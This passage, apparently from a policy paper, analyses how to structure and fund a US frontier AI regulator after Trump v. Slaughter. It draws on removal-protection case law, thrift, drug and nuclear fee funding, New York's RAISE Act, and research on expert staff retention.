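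The case closest to frontier AI is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Three weeks later he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, who said the president had given no cause. The commissioners then had to judge reactor designs against a presidential deadline, knowing that a colleague had just lost his job. The order may still prove good policy, since critics of several political persuasions had called the commission too slow. It will take years of reactor operation to show whether safety suffered.

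In May 2025 the administration also moved to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, a day after the office released a report concluding that some training of AI models on copyrighted works was probably unlawful. The timing does not prove that the report was the reason. Perlmutter sued, and the Supreme Court left in place a lower court's order keeping her in office during the lawsuit.

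### The case against protection

*Humphrey's Executor* counts against the hope that protected officials will resist industry. Gorsuch recounts in a separate opinion that Humphrey had close ties to Northwest lumber companies, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed before he joined the commission. Humphrey publicly called the FTC an instrument of oppression. Roosevelt had just won an election and wanted a commissioner who believed in the agency's work, but the law did not allow him to dismiss Humphrey for that reason.

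The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider the American agency closest to proven capture, also had members with for-cause protection. The board still shielded established airlines for decades, and a president who wanted competition helped end the practice through his appointments. A protected AI commissioner might meet the same six developers every week and rarely meet a voter. If the commissioner gradually adopted the companies' views, the president could hardly call the resulting leniency "neglect of duty" and would have to wait for the term to end.

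Roberts adds that officials protected from the president still face political pressure, because Congress gains influence as the president loses it. Companies lobby congressional committees too, and a committee chair who controls an agency's budget can influence it as much as a president can.

Electing regulators directly seems to change their decisions. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) found that American states with elected utility regulators had lower electricity prices than states with appointed ones. They explain that voters weigh many other issues when choosing a governor, so governors can appoint regulators who favour the industry without losing many votes. This supports the complaint that unelected officials neglect consumers, but it weakens the *Slaughter* majority's answer. Voters choose a president on even more issues than a governor, and few would change their vote over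 a classified test of one AI model.

Which risk is greater depends on where the industry has more influence. For-cause protection would help if developers are closer to the White House than to the regulator, but it would do harm if they have captured the regulator and a new president wants to end that influence. The first case seems more pressing in late 2026, when the largest developers are negotiating accords directly with the president. But a statute has to outlast one administration, and after *Slaughter* Congress can no longer make this choice anyway.

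### Rules about the regulator's leaders

Congress could still write for-cause protection into an AI statute and hope that a later Court changes its mind, but a developer that disliked an order could then delay it for years by challenging the protection in court. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to use *Slaughter* to challenge what agencies with unlawful protection have done. In earlier cases, the Court struck down the protection and left the rest of the agency intact. Congress should not reverse that rule by providing that the regulator's powers end if its protection is struck down, because a developer could then escape regulation altogether by winning a lawsuit about dismissals.

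Fixed terms carry almost no legal risk. Roberts's opinion accepts them as long as the president can end one early, so they don't guarantee that an official will serve a full term. But a president who wants to keep the head of a regulator must seek Senate confirmation again every few years, which is a useful check on a head who has become too friendly with both the companies and the White House.

The law can also set qualifications for the agency's head. *Myers* allowed this as long as the president keeps a real choice. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management. President George W. Bush signed the law but objected that it ruled out many good candidates. An AI statute could require experience in evaluating dangerous technology, which would exclude a campaign donor with no relevant background. A requirement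 to have built frontier models would be harder to defend in court, and would leave the president choosing mainly among the developers' current and former employees.

Congress could require the president to explain a dismissal. The law on inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A federal judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them, partly because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. After *Slaughter*, the waiting period is vulnerable to legal challenge because it keeps in office someone the president wants gone. A duty to send Congress the reasons within a week after a dismissal should be safer, since it would not delay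 the dismissal. It might still deter a president from dismissing an official who had just failed a model from a company friendly with the president.

Voting rules can protect a commission's decisions even if the president can dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service observes that if one party may hold only a bare majority of seats, a supermajority requirement gives the minority a veto but makes decisions somewhat slower. The law could let a five-member AI commission restrict a model with three votes but require four to release one that had failed a mandatory test. If a president dismissed the opposition members, the commission couldn't approve such a model until the Senate confirmed more members. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, but no case has tested one designed so plainly to make up for lost removal protection. A president could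 also get around the rule by filling the minority seats with independents who would vote with the majority.

Congress can limit the damage of any single dismissal by giving the regulator fewer powers, or powers that expire. Gorsuch warns that presidents can now coordinate agencies that used to act separately, so a company out of favour might escape one agency only to face another. Congress normally needs two-thirds of both chambers to take a power back, because presidents rarely sign away their own authority. A power that lapses after, say, six years ends without that vote, though the expiry date also gives developers an occasion to lobby for the end of regulation.

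### Rules about staff and their findings

Career staff run the tests, so their protection may matter more than their leader's. Civil-service law lets most of them appeal against dismissal and requires the agency to have a reason connected with their work. The Supreme Court held in 1886 that Congress could restrict the dismissal of inferior officers whom a department head appoints. *Slaughter* left that decision in place, but Sotomayor saw little in the majority's logic that would limit it to agency heads. The next test may be the case of two immigration judges whom the administration dismissed. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* reported in August that a federal appeals court would hear it in the autumn.

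The administration has already weakened these protections by regulation. Civil-service law exempts certain jobs that involve making or advocating policy, and a 2026 rule extends the exemption to tens of thousands more positions. An official who decides how to test a model for biological danger could plausibly fall under it. An AI statute could say that people who design, run or interpret tests do not hold policy-making jobs. This would prevent a later regulation from reclassifying them, but a court could still rule that the Constitution lets the president dismiss them.

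Giving technical staff the final decision by law would be legally dangerous, though simpler still. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that patent judges could not make final decisions for the executive branch without review by a Senate-confirmed superior. A safer rule would have staff record their finding before the agency head sees it, let the head overrule it only with written reasons, and send both documents to Congress, with a classified version where necessary.

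Such a record can defeat political interference in court. In 2011 the health secretary overruled the Food and Drug Administration, which was ready to let people of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge reversed the secretary's decision as politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, relying heavily on what the agency's scientists had written. The reversal came 16 months after the decision, which would be far too long for a dispute over an AI model's release, so a statute would also need to provide a fast route to court.

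### Officials the president cannot dismiss

The *Slaughter* majority accepted that Congress may have independent bodies to assist with its own work. Congress could therefore set up an office in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, to test models and report the results. The president would have no say over its staff. The office could not give developers orders, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Its reports would at least make it harder for a regulator under White House pressure to claim that a model had passed a test it failed.

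A separate tribunal, with members protected from dismissal, might hear developers' appeals. The Court left open whether members of such courts can have that protection, so this is a reasonable gamble. However, the tribunal would do more to help companies that receive unfair orders than to protect the public from lenient ones.

The president cannot dismiss state officials. A federal AI statute could let state attorneys general sue developers under it, as the 2010 law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does for consumer finance. Industry would find it harder to win over fifty attorneys general than one agency. But few of them employ anyone who can evaluate a frontier model, they cannot readily see classified results, and many want to run for governor. The arrangement also carries some constitutional risk. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a law that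 made local police check gun buyers, partly because it had them carry out a federal programme without meaningful presidential control. Letting states sue is different from ordering them to act, but after *Slaughter* a developer's lawyers would certainly cite that reasoning. Congress could also withdraw the states' role at any time, or override state AI laws.

The president cannot dismiss the members of a private board only if the board is truly private. The more power Congress gives the board over other companies, the harder it is to defend its private status in court.

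## Fees from developers or money from Congress

Congress can weaken a regulator by cutting its budget. A cut attracts less attention than dismissing the regulator's head and can do more lasting damage, because testers who lose their jobs soon find others. The drafters of an AI statute therefore have to decide who funds the regulator and who can stop the funding.

### Ways to pay for a regulator

Under the simplest arrangement, Congress funds the agency each year from general taxation, as it does the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The regulated companies pay no fees, so they have no leverage over the agency as customers. But they can lobby the few members of Congress who write the spending bills, and can argue that the agency is wasteful instead of publicly calling for weaker safety rules. Such an agency also has to stop most of its work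 when Congress fails to pass a budget, as happened for 43 days in autumn 2025.

Other agencies charge fees but may spend only what Congress appropriates. The Securities and Exchange Commission collects a tiny fee on sales of shares and adjusts the rate to raise about as much as Congress has appropriated. This arrangement makes a larger budget easier to accept, since taxpayers do not pay for it, but it gives the agency no extra independence because Congress still sets the amount.

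Some agencies keep the fees they collect and spend them without a yearly vote in Congress. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charges each bank a fee twice a year. Companies cannot cut the OCC's funding by lobbying the congressional spending committees, but the agency depends on the banks it supervises for money.

A general levy spreads the cost over a whole activity. Most of the Federal Aviation Administration's money comes from aviation taxes, including one on passengers' tickets, so no single airline can do much harm to its budget, but Congress can. In the summer of 2011, Congress let the agency's authority lapse for about two weeks. Nearly 4,000 employees went home without pay, and the government lost the revenue from the ticket tax.

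### Banks that could choose their regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is the standard warning against fee funding. Congress created it in 1989 to regulate thrifts (savings and loans), which are banks that specialise in mortgages. It funded itself by charging thrifts fees based on their size, condition and complexity. The largest thrift, Washington Mutual, paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

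Washington Mutual moved into risky mortgages in 2005 and collapsed in September 2008, with $307 billion in assets. The Treasury's inspector general told the Senate that the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), spent 17,285 hours examining it in 2003 and over 31,000 in 2007 (*Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, 2010). Examiners criticised the bank's lending standards year after year. Yet OTS rated the bank 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 until February 2008, and took no enforcement action over its soundness before 2008. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, found that OTS even relied on the bank's own computer system to track whether the bank had fixed the problems.

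The best-known evidence that the fees caused this leniency is a 2007 email in which the OTS director told his staff that Washington Mutual's chief executive wanted to have lunch, and added, "He's my largest constituent." Levin (2010) quoted the email in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* but suggested only that the fees "may be" part of the explanation. Other explanations are that the agency's leaders believed in light regulation and that the bank was making money. In 2005 the examiner in charge wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that had not suffered real losses.

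OTS charged higher fees to thrifts in poor condition, so the fee schedule gave it no reason to flatter Washington Mutual. A lower rating would have raised the agency's income, at least for a while, but the bank might then have left. American banks can change regulator by changing their charter, the licence under which they operate, and OTS had been gaining from this. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to it from the OCC in the spring of 2007, and the news report *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008) called Countrywide "a lucrative catch" for an agency that competed with other regulators for large firms. ProPublica reported that, according to a former Countrywide executive, the company expected OTS to be "more lenient", for example about letting loan officers help choose property appraisers.

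Countrywide wanted looser rules, not lower fees, and the same was probably true of Washington Mutual, since $30 million was a small cost for it. Washington Mutual calculated that obeying new federal guidance on risky mortgages would cut its lending by 33%. After the guidance appeared in October 2006, other agencies told their banks to follow it promptly, but OTS gave its thrifts more time. A small fee can therefore create a large conflict of interest, because the conflict depends on how much the agency needs the money and how much the company would gain by switching regulators.

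The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, is a useful comparison because banks fund it too. It pressed OTS to lower Washington Mutual's rating, and OTS resisted until a week before the bank failed. The FDIC had about $45 billion in its insurance fund and faced a possible claim from a $300 billion bank, so it stood to lose far more from a failure than from angering a bank that paid into the fund. Frontier AI has no equivalent insurer. A regulator funded by developers would lose income if one of them left, but others would bear most of the losses from a disaster.

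The wider comparison between regulators is suggestive but crude. *Neglect and Inaction* (Center for Responsible Lending, 2009), a consumer group's brief, reported that in September 2008 the share of home loans in trouble was twice as high at national banks as at state banks, and more than four times as high at federal thrifts as at state thrifts. National banks and federal thrifts pay their federal supervisor, while state banks pay their state supervisor but get federal supervision free (Blair and Kushmeider, *Challenges to the Dual Banking System*, 2006). But the lenders also differed in location, size and the kind of borrower they sought, and any of these could explain the gap.

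Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, accounted for some of these differences by using kinks in bank regulators' fee schedules, which are sizes above which each further dollar of a bank's assets adds less to its fee. In an invented example, growing from $1.9 billion to $2 billion might add $10,000 to a bank's fee, while growing by another $100 million might add only $7,000. Banks just above and just below a kink should otherwise be alike, so a change in the regulator's treatment there suggests that the fee is the cause. They found that higher fees went with more lenient supervision, and that banks used the leniency to take more risk.

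This is better evidence than the Washington Mutual case because it does not depend on one agency's culture or one director's email. But the banks in the study could switch regulators, so we cannot infer from it whether fees would have the same effect on an agency whose fee payers could not switch.

Congress abolished OTS in 2010 and transferred most of its supervision to the OCC, which is also funded by fees. *The death of a regulator* found that supervision of the former OTS banks became stricter, and that their lending to small businesses then rose by roughly 10%, mostly at banks with plenty of capital. If fees alone made regulators lenient, the transfer should have changed little. Removing a rival that advertised its leniency seems to have mattered more, though the financial crisis had also made every regulator more cautious.

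Banks can still leave the federal system, and the OCC's fee rules for 2026 include a refund for those that do, according to *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*.

### Drug companies and review deadlines

Drug companies cannot choose their regulator in this way, because any new medicine sold in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the 1980s, approval often took more than two years, largely because the agency had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to decide on most standard applications within twelve months (later ten) and most priority ones within six.

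The fees paid for roughly a thousand more staff over the first decade. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Today fees cover about two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. The FDA's experience is the strongest argument for charging the industry when a technical regulator cannot afford enough experts.

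Faster decisions might also be worse. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA's approvals bunched up in the weeks before each review deadline. Compared with drugs approved at any other time, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting the most serious kind of warning label.

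Those estimates are imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the dataset contained errors and that the association was no longer statistically significant after correction. Carpenter's team accepted some corrections, reran the analysis and reported that drugs approved near deadlines still had more safety problems. Carpenter and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a longer study in 2012. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a recent review, describes the finding as suggesting a potential link between deadlines and the quality of decisions, which seems about right.

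Selection is also a problem, because reviewers can approve easy drugs early. The drugs still under review near the deadline may be the difficult ones, which might have caused more problems however long the review took. But the bunching shows that deadlines changed when reviewers decided.

Even if the deadlines did some harm, patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the 1992 law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Studies summarised in *Special FDA designations for drug development* found that drugs with priority review were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval, but also brought larger health gains. These benefits and harms are hard to attribute entirely to the fees, because Congress and the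 FDA also created several other fast routes to approval during these decades, as *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* describes.

The dispute over deadlines is more about the terms attached to the fees than the fees themselves, since a government could charge companies without promising them fast reviews. But the drug industry has a regular opportunity to set terms because the fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate goals with industry groups and then send the result to Congress. The current law expires at the end of September 2027. If Congress did not renew it, the agency would lose the money for much of its reviewing staff, so neither the FDA nor Congress can easily refuse a deal.

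For the first ten years, those terms let the FDA spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on watching for harm from drugs already on sale. The law also stopped the FDA from spending the fees unless Congress kept up its ordinary funding. This condition was meant to keep Congress from replacing its own money with the industry's, but it also led the FDA to protect drug review at the expense of its other work.

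Frontier developers would have good reason to want a similar bargain, in which they pay fees in exchange for quick tests before release. To protect the public, the bargain must let the regulator spend fees on monitoring models after release, because developers can alter a certified model. It must also let the regulator extend a review if testers find something alarming on the last day. A statute could allow extensions but require written reasons and set a firm limit, so that the regulator cannot delay a safe model indefinitely.

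### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates. Congress required this in 1990 to reduce the federal deficit, not to make the commission independent. The yearly fee for each operating reactor is more than $5 million, and companies that apply for a licence pay a little over $300 an hour for reviewers' time. Under a 2024 law, developers of advanced reactors pay less than half that hourly rate.

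A utility can escape the $5 million fee only by closing its reactor, so the NRC has little reason to fear losing a payer. But fee funding does not protect it from lobbying, because Congress still votes the commission's budget and the fees only reimburse the Treasury. Senator Pete Domenici, a supporter of nuclear power, wrote in a 2004 book that he threatened in 1998 to cut the commission's budget by about a third unless it changed its approach to the industry. He could make that threat even though the industry's fees would have covered the money he proposed to cut. The commission cut staff and reformed its inspections soon afterwards. Some of those reforms were probably sensible, since even friendly critics found the old system arbitrary.

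The NRC also had trouble when it lost payers. The commission used to divide most of its costs among the remaining reactors, so each closure raised everyone else's bill. The utilities complained, and in 2019 Congress capped the yearly fee. With about 94 reactors, one closure adds around 1% to the others' share. Under the same rule, losing one payer would raise the others' bills far more in an industry with only five or six.

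Hourly fees make a company with an unusual design pay more because the reviewers have more to learn, and this burdens small newcomers most. If an AI regulator billed developers for every hour of testing, they would pay for the extra hours its own inexperience added, and the largest developers could afford this most easily.

### Consumer finance

Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from both kinds of pressure. The Federal Reserve funds the bureau, so banks do not pay it directly and Congress does not vote on its budget each year. Its director requests what is "reasonably necessary", up to a ceiling. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in 2024, holding that the Constitution requires only a law that names a source of money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. A permanently funded AI regulator would very likely pass that test.

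The arrangement survived in court, but in July 2025 Congress lowered the funding ceiling from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. It did so in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Most changes to an agency's powers need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Opponents of a regulator may therefore find it easier to cut its funding than to reduce its powers.

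The bureau's own acting director, Russell Vought, did even more damage. In February 2025 he told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve. In November the administration's lawyers argued that the bureau could no longer lawfully draw any funds. The law lets it draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the lawyers read as profits, and the Federal Reserve had made none since 2022. A federal judge rejected that reading on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million.

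Congress designed this funding for a director whom the president could not easily dismiss. Now that the president can, only the president's appointee controls money that bypasses Congress. An agency head who wants to do nothing can decline to collect it, and one who wants to punish a disfavoured company doesn't have to fear the spending committees. Yearly appropriations at least give Congress some control over a regulator that the White House directs. That is a real argument for them after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and older writing on secure funding did not have to consider it.

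If Congress chooses secure funding, it should make the payments automatic. The Treasury could collect the charge and credit it to the regulator each quarter by formula, whether or not the agency's head requested it. This would remove the easiest way for a head to shut the agency down, which is to stop requesting money, though it would not force a reluctant head to spend the money well.

### What a payer can do to the regulator

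The evidence from these industries suggests asking whether the payer of any fee can leave, withhold the money or renegotiate the terms. Thrifts could leave their regulator, while drug companies can't leave but can renegotiate every five years. Nuclear utilities can do neither on their own, though they can lobby Congress. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor is in a worse position than any of these regulators, because the company can hire someone else.

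Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI regulator needs $200 million a year, much of it to pay people whom developers also want to hire. Congress could charge five developers in proportion to their revenue, with payments of $70 million, $50 million, $40 million, $25 million and $15 million. Or it could charge one cent for each hour that an advanced AI chip runs in a commercial data centre. If companies used 20 billion chip-hours a year, this levy would also raise $200 million, from perhaps 400 payers, the largest of which might account for 12% of the total.

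| | Fees from five developers | Levy on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's contribution | $70 million | $24 million |
| Budget if that payer leaves | $130 million | $176 million |
| Rise in other payers' charges to fill the gap | 54% | 14% |

At $400,000 per employee, including equipment, the regulator would lose 175 jobs if the largest developer stopped paying the fee, compared with 60 if the largest levy payer stopped paying the levy. The regulator could make up the shortfall by charging the others more, but under the fee, the second-largest developer's bill would rise from $50 million to about $77 million, and that developer might then look for a way to avoid paying too.

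The regulator's incentive to be lenient depends on both the size of the payment and the chance of losing it. If ordering a developer to fix its model made that developer 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the order would cost the regulator an expected $7 million under the fee (10% of $70 million) and $2.4 million under the levy. If the developer couldn't leave, the order would cost the regulator nothing under either system. Preventing developers from leaving is therefore more important than increasing the number of payers.

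If the fee applied only to models trained in the United States, a developer could leave by training its next model abroad. If the fee applied only above a fixed amount of computing power, the developer could try to design a model that stayed just below the threshold. And if Congress let developers choose between a federal regulator and a state one, or among several licensed assessors, these overseers could start competing for developers, repeating the rivalry that helped to ruin thrift supervision. Congress could prevent most of this by charging every company that sells access to frontier models to American customers, wherever it trains them, because few developers would give up the American market to avoid a strict examiner.

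A levy on computing power has weaknesses too. The companies that build frontier models also own or rent a large part of the world's AI chips. If five of them used 80% of the chip-hours, the levy would be nearly as concentrated as the fee. It would also charge hospitals, banks and film studios for risks they did not create, which is not obviously fair. Each of them would have too little at stake to lobby hard, which helps the regulator. Congress could exempt small users, but the regulator would then depend more on large ones for its funding.

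Withholding fees is easier to prevent. The law can require a company to pay first and dispute the bill afterwards, with interest and penalties for late payment, as tax law often does. A reserve worth a year's spending would help the regulator survive a long court case or a developer's sudden departure, although a hostile head can use a reserve as an excuse to stop collecting money, as happened at the CFPB.

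Congress should write the fee formula into the statute. If the regulator could set each developer's fee freely, a White House that disliked a company could punish it with a larger fee, and a friendly company could bargain for a smaller one. Congress can still leave some room for adjustment. The Supreme Court upheld safety fees on pipeline companies in 1989, and in 2025 it upheld a charge on telecoms companies, with a rate that regulators adjust to cover the cost of a subsidy programme.

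If the fee formula had no expiry date, AI companies would also not get to negotiate every five years, as drug companies do. But a later Congress could still change the formula to the regulator's disadvantage, and Congress would have fewer chances to notice that the agency was wasting money. A longer cycle, such as ten years, would still allow a review. If the old charge continued until Congress passed a new one, there would be no deadline to favour the companies that pay.

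### New York's AI office

New York has already chosen to charge developers. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department gets broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

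The online encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a system under which large frontier developers must file disclosure statements with the office and split its costs through "pro rata assessments". The office will receive reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours, and will publish yearly reports on AI safety from 2028. The state attorney general can sue developers for civil penalties.

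This kind of funding suits the department because it already bills the banks and insurers it regulates for its running costs. Under the state constitution, the legislature must still appropriate the money before the department can spend it. New York's arrangement resembles the NRC's more than the OCC's because developers pay for the office but legislators decide how much it may spend.

How the office divides its costs among developers will matter to the smaller ones. If the office cost $6 million a year (an invented figure) and six developers paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million. That is trivial for the richest developers but more noticeable for a company that has only just grown large enough to be covered. Shares based on revenue would be fairer, but the office would then depend more heavily on one or two companies.

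A single developer would find it hard to leave. To avoid a small assessment, it would have to keep its frontier models out of New York and lose customers in one of the world's main financial centres. Even if a developer won favour with the office that regulates it, the attorney general could still sue. The attorney general is elected and has a separate budget that does not depend on the assessments.

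A developer that wants to stop paying New York's assessments would do better to lobby in Washington than to threaten to leave the state. Congress could override the whole act, which would end the assessments for every developer. Short of that, Davis Polk notes that the office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, so a weaker federal rule could replace part of New York's if the office agreed.

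## Hiring and keeping technical staff

A secure budget lets a regulator recruit staff, but it can't buy all the expertise the regulator needs. Even someone who has built frontier models must learn the regulator's legal powers, its classified threat reports and each developer's record of incidents. Much of this knowledge is worth little to any other employer. Staff are more likely to learn it if their work influences decisions and they expect to stay, so a regulator's structure affects its expertise as well as its independence.

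### Why officials become experts

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, set out this argument as a mathematical model with two kinds of official. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about material rewards. Only the officials themselves know which kind they are. Events happen in this order:

1. The legislature decides how much discretion a new official will have, meaning how far the official may move policy from a set starting point.
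2. The official chooses whether to spend effort on becoming an expert. Experts learn facts that affect how a policy will turn out, and everyone else has to guess.
3. The official sets policy within the legislature's limits.
4. The official chooses whether to stay for a second period or take an outside job that pays more. An official who wants to stay may still lose the post.
5. The legislature sets the limits for the second period, knowing whether the official became an expert.

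Slackers never become experts, because they gain nothing from expertise and plan to leave anyway. Zealots may, because the legislature will want to give experts more discretion than newcomers, since experts can adapt policy to the facts. Only zealots value this discretion, and they may value it enough to accept lower pay.

Influence, pay and job security together affect whether an official finds it worthwhile to become an expert. Suppose, as an invented example, that becoming an expert takes effort equivalent to $100,000, and that better decisions in the first period are worth $60,000 to the official. Staying on as an expert, instead of leaving the work to a successor, is worth another $80,000 but means giving up $20,000 in outside pay. If *p* is the chance of keeping the post, learning is worthwhile when 60,000 + *p* × (80,000 − 20,000) is more than 100,000, which means *p* must be more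 than two-thirds.

| | Value of staying on | Pay given up | Chance of keeping the post needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $80,000 | $20,000 | 67% |
| Wider pay gap | $80,000 | $30,000 | 80% |
| Much wider pay gap | $80,000 | $45,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Less influence | $55,000 | $20,000 | Even certainty is not enough |

Job security encourages learning, but it cannot make up for a very large pay gap or for a job without influence.

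The model has two possible outcomes. In the "regime of clerkship", the legislature gives officials no discretion, nobody becomes an expert, and everyone leaves after the first period. In "politicized competence", zealots become experts and try to stay, and the legislature accepts that they will steer policy somewhat towards their own views. The legislature cannot have neutral experts who carry out its wishes, because people without policy views have no reason to learn. The people who accept a large pay cut to test frontier AI models will therefore probably hold stronger opinions about AI than most voters do.

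The model also implies that when zealots are common, each has less reason to learn and stay, because another zealot will probably do the work if they leave.

Gailmard and Patty's argument requires only that part of an official's expertise lose its value outside government. But they also assume that expertise does not raise outside pay enough to lead slackers to acquire it too. That assumption may fail for AI, because a developer would pay well for someone who has spent two years finding dangerous behaviour in its rivals' models. Some people might join the regulator to gain that experience and then leave. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extend this work to pay and promotion, and conclude that good personnel policies look quite different depending on whether staff can sell their expertise to private employers.

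### Evidence on influence and leaving

Bertelli and Lewis (2013), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, used a 2007–08 survey of federal executives to study who expected to leave. About 29% of the career officials who answered said they were somewhat or very likely to leave within a year. Those who agreed that only experience inside their agency could teach them the job were three to six percentage points less likely to expect to leave. Where outside jobs were plentiful, this effect disappeared and seemed to reverse slightly. Bertelli and Lewis infer that the people leaving such agencies are capable and that private employers want them for their general ability.

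The likelihood of planning to leave was also four points lower where career officials had a lot of influence relative to political appointees than where they had little. The effect is modest and concerns intentions, not actual departures.

In the survey, only 15% of respondents at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to leave within a year, compared with 40% at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). FTC staff were among the least likely to say that their work could be learned only on the job, and among the most likely to see senior colleagues move to companies that dealt with the agency. An AI regulator would probably be more like the FTC, because other employers would want its testers' skills.

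According to Richardson's *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences* (2017), agencies lose expertise when appointees hold most of the influence over policy, because more people leave and those who remain invest less in learning. For a related article in *The Journal of Politics*, Richardson surveyed federal executives and found that those who disagreed with their appointees were more likely to see their agency as politicised. Executives who saw it that way were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. Some of them may have called the agency politicised because they were already unhappy there, so the survey cannot prove whether the perception or the unhappiness came first.

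*Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* examined how Israeli civil servants responded to a government plan to weaken the Supreme Court and replace legal advisers with political appointees. Those who saw the plan as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave and less likely to speak up or work hard. They also expected to have less influence in future.

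Ordinary changes of government have had smaller effects. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) examined actual departures. According to Federal News Network, about 8% of senior executives normally leave each year. A new administration's first year adds 1.6 percentage points, or about 100 people, and an ideological mismatch adds another 0.6 points. Most career executives therefore stay when a president they dislike takes office. But a testing team of twenty could lose most of its knowledge of biological risks if two people resigned.

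In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are accurate, the center's testers lost one of their main ways to influence what developers and other agencies do. Under the model, some of them would then leave, or stop learning things that only the center needs.

### Political appointees and career managers

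An agency's leaders also affect its expertise. Lewis compared 614 programmes, collected the biographies of the bureau chiefs responsible for them, and found lower PART scores under political appointees.

| | Career managers | Senate-confirmed appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Average total PART score | 69.6 | 63.5 |
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 25% |
| Average time in the post | 38 months | 20 months |
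| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 46% |

Programmes run by appointees scored five to six points lower after Lewis adjusted for the programme's type and size, the bureau's structure and the politics of the programme's creation. For a programme near the bottom of the ranking, that is roughly the difference between the 5th percentile and the 10th. The gap is real but not huge, and it disappeared when Lewis used OMB's broad ratings, such as "effective" and "adequate", instead of the numerical scores.

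Experience in the same bureau and time in the post explain much of the gap. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before scored four to five points higher, and another ten months in the post was associated with 2 to 2.5 more points, though this benefit shrank over time. More degrees, private management experience and experience in other federal departments did not help. The last of these results suggests that general knowledge of government is a poor substitute for knowing one agency well. All these results became weaker when Lewis allowed for differences between departments.

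Presidents might also send appointees to the hardest programmes, which would lower the scores unfairly. Lewis tested for this statistically and found no sign that it distorted the result, although such tests can miss distortion.

Programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. Only 7% of the observations involved such chiefs, and their agencies may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding is one more reason to write a fixed term into the statute, even though the president can now end it early.

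Appointees' results also vary with their background. Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, compared performance scores for 1,016 programmes and found that those run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lowest. This strengthens the case for requiring relevant experience by law.

### Empty posts

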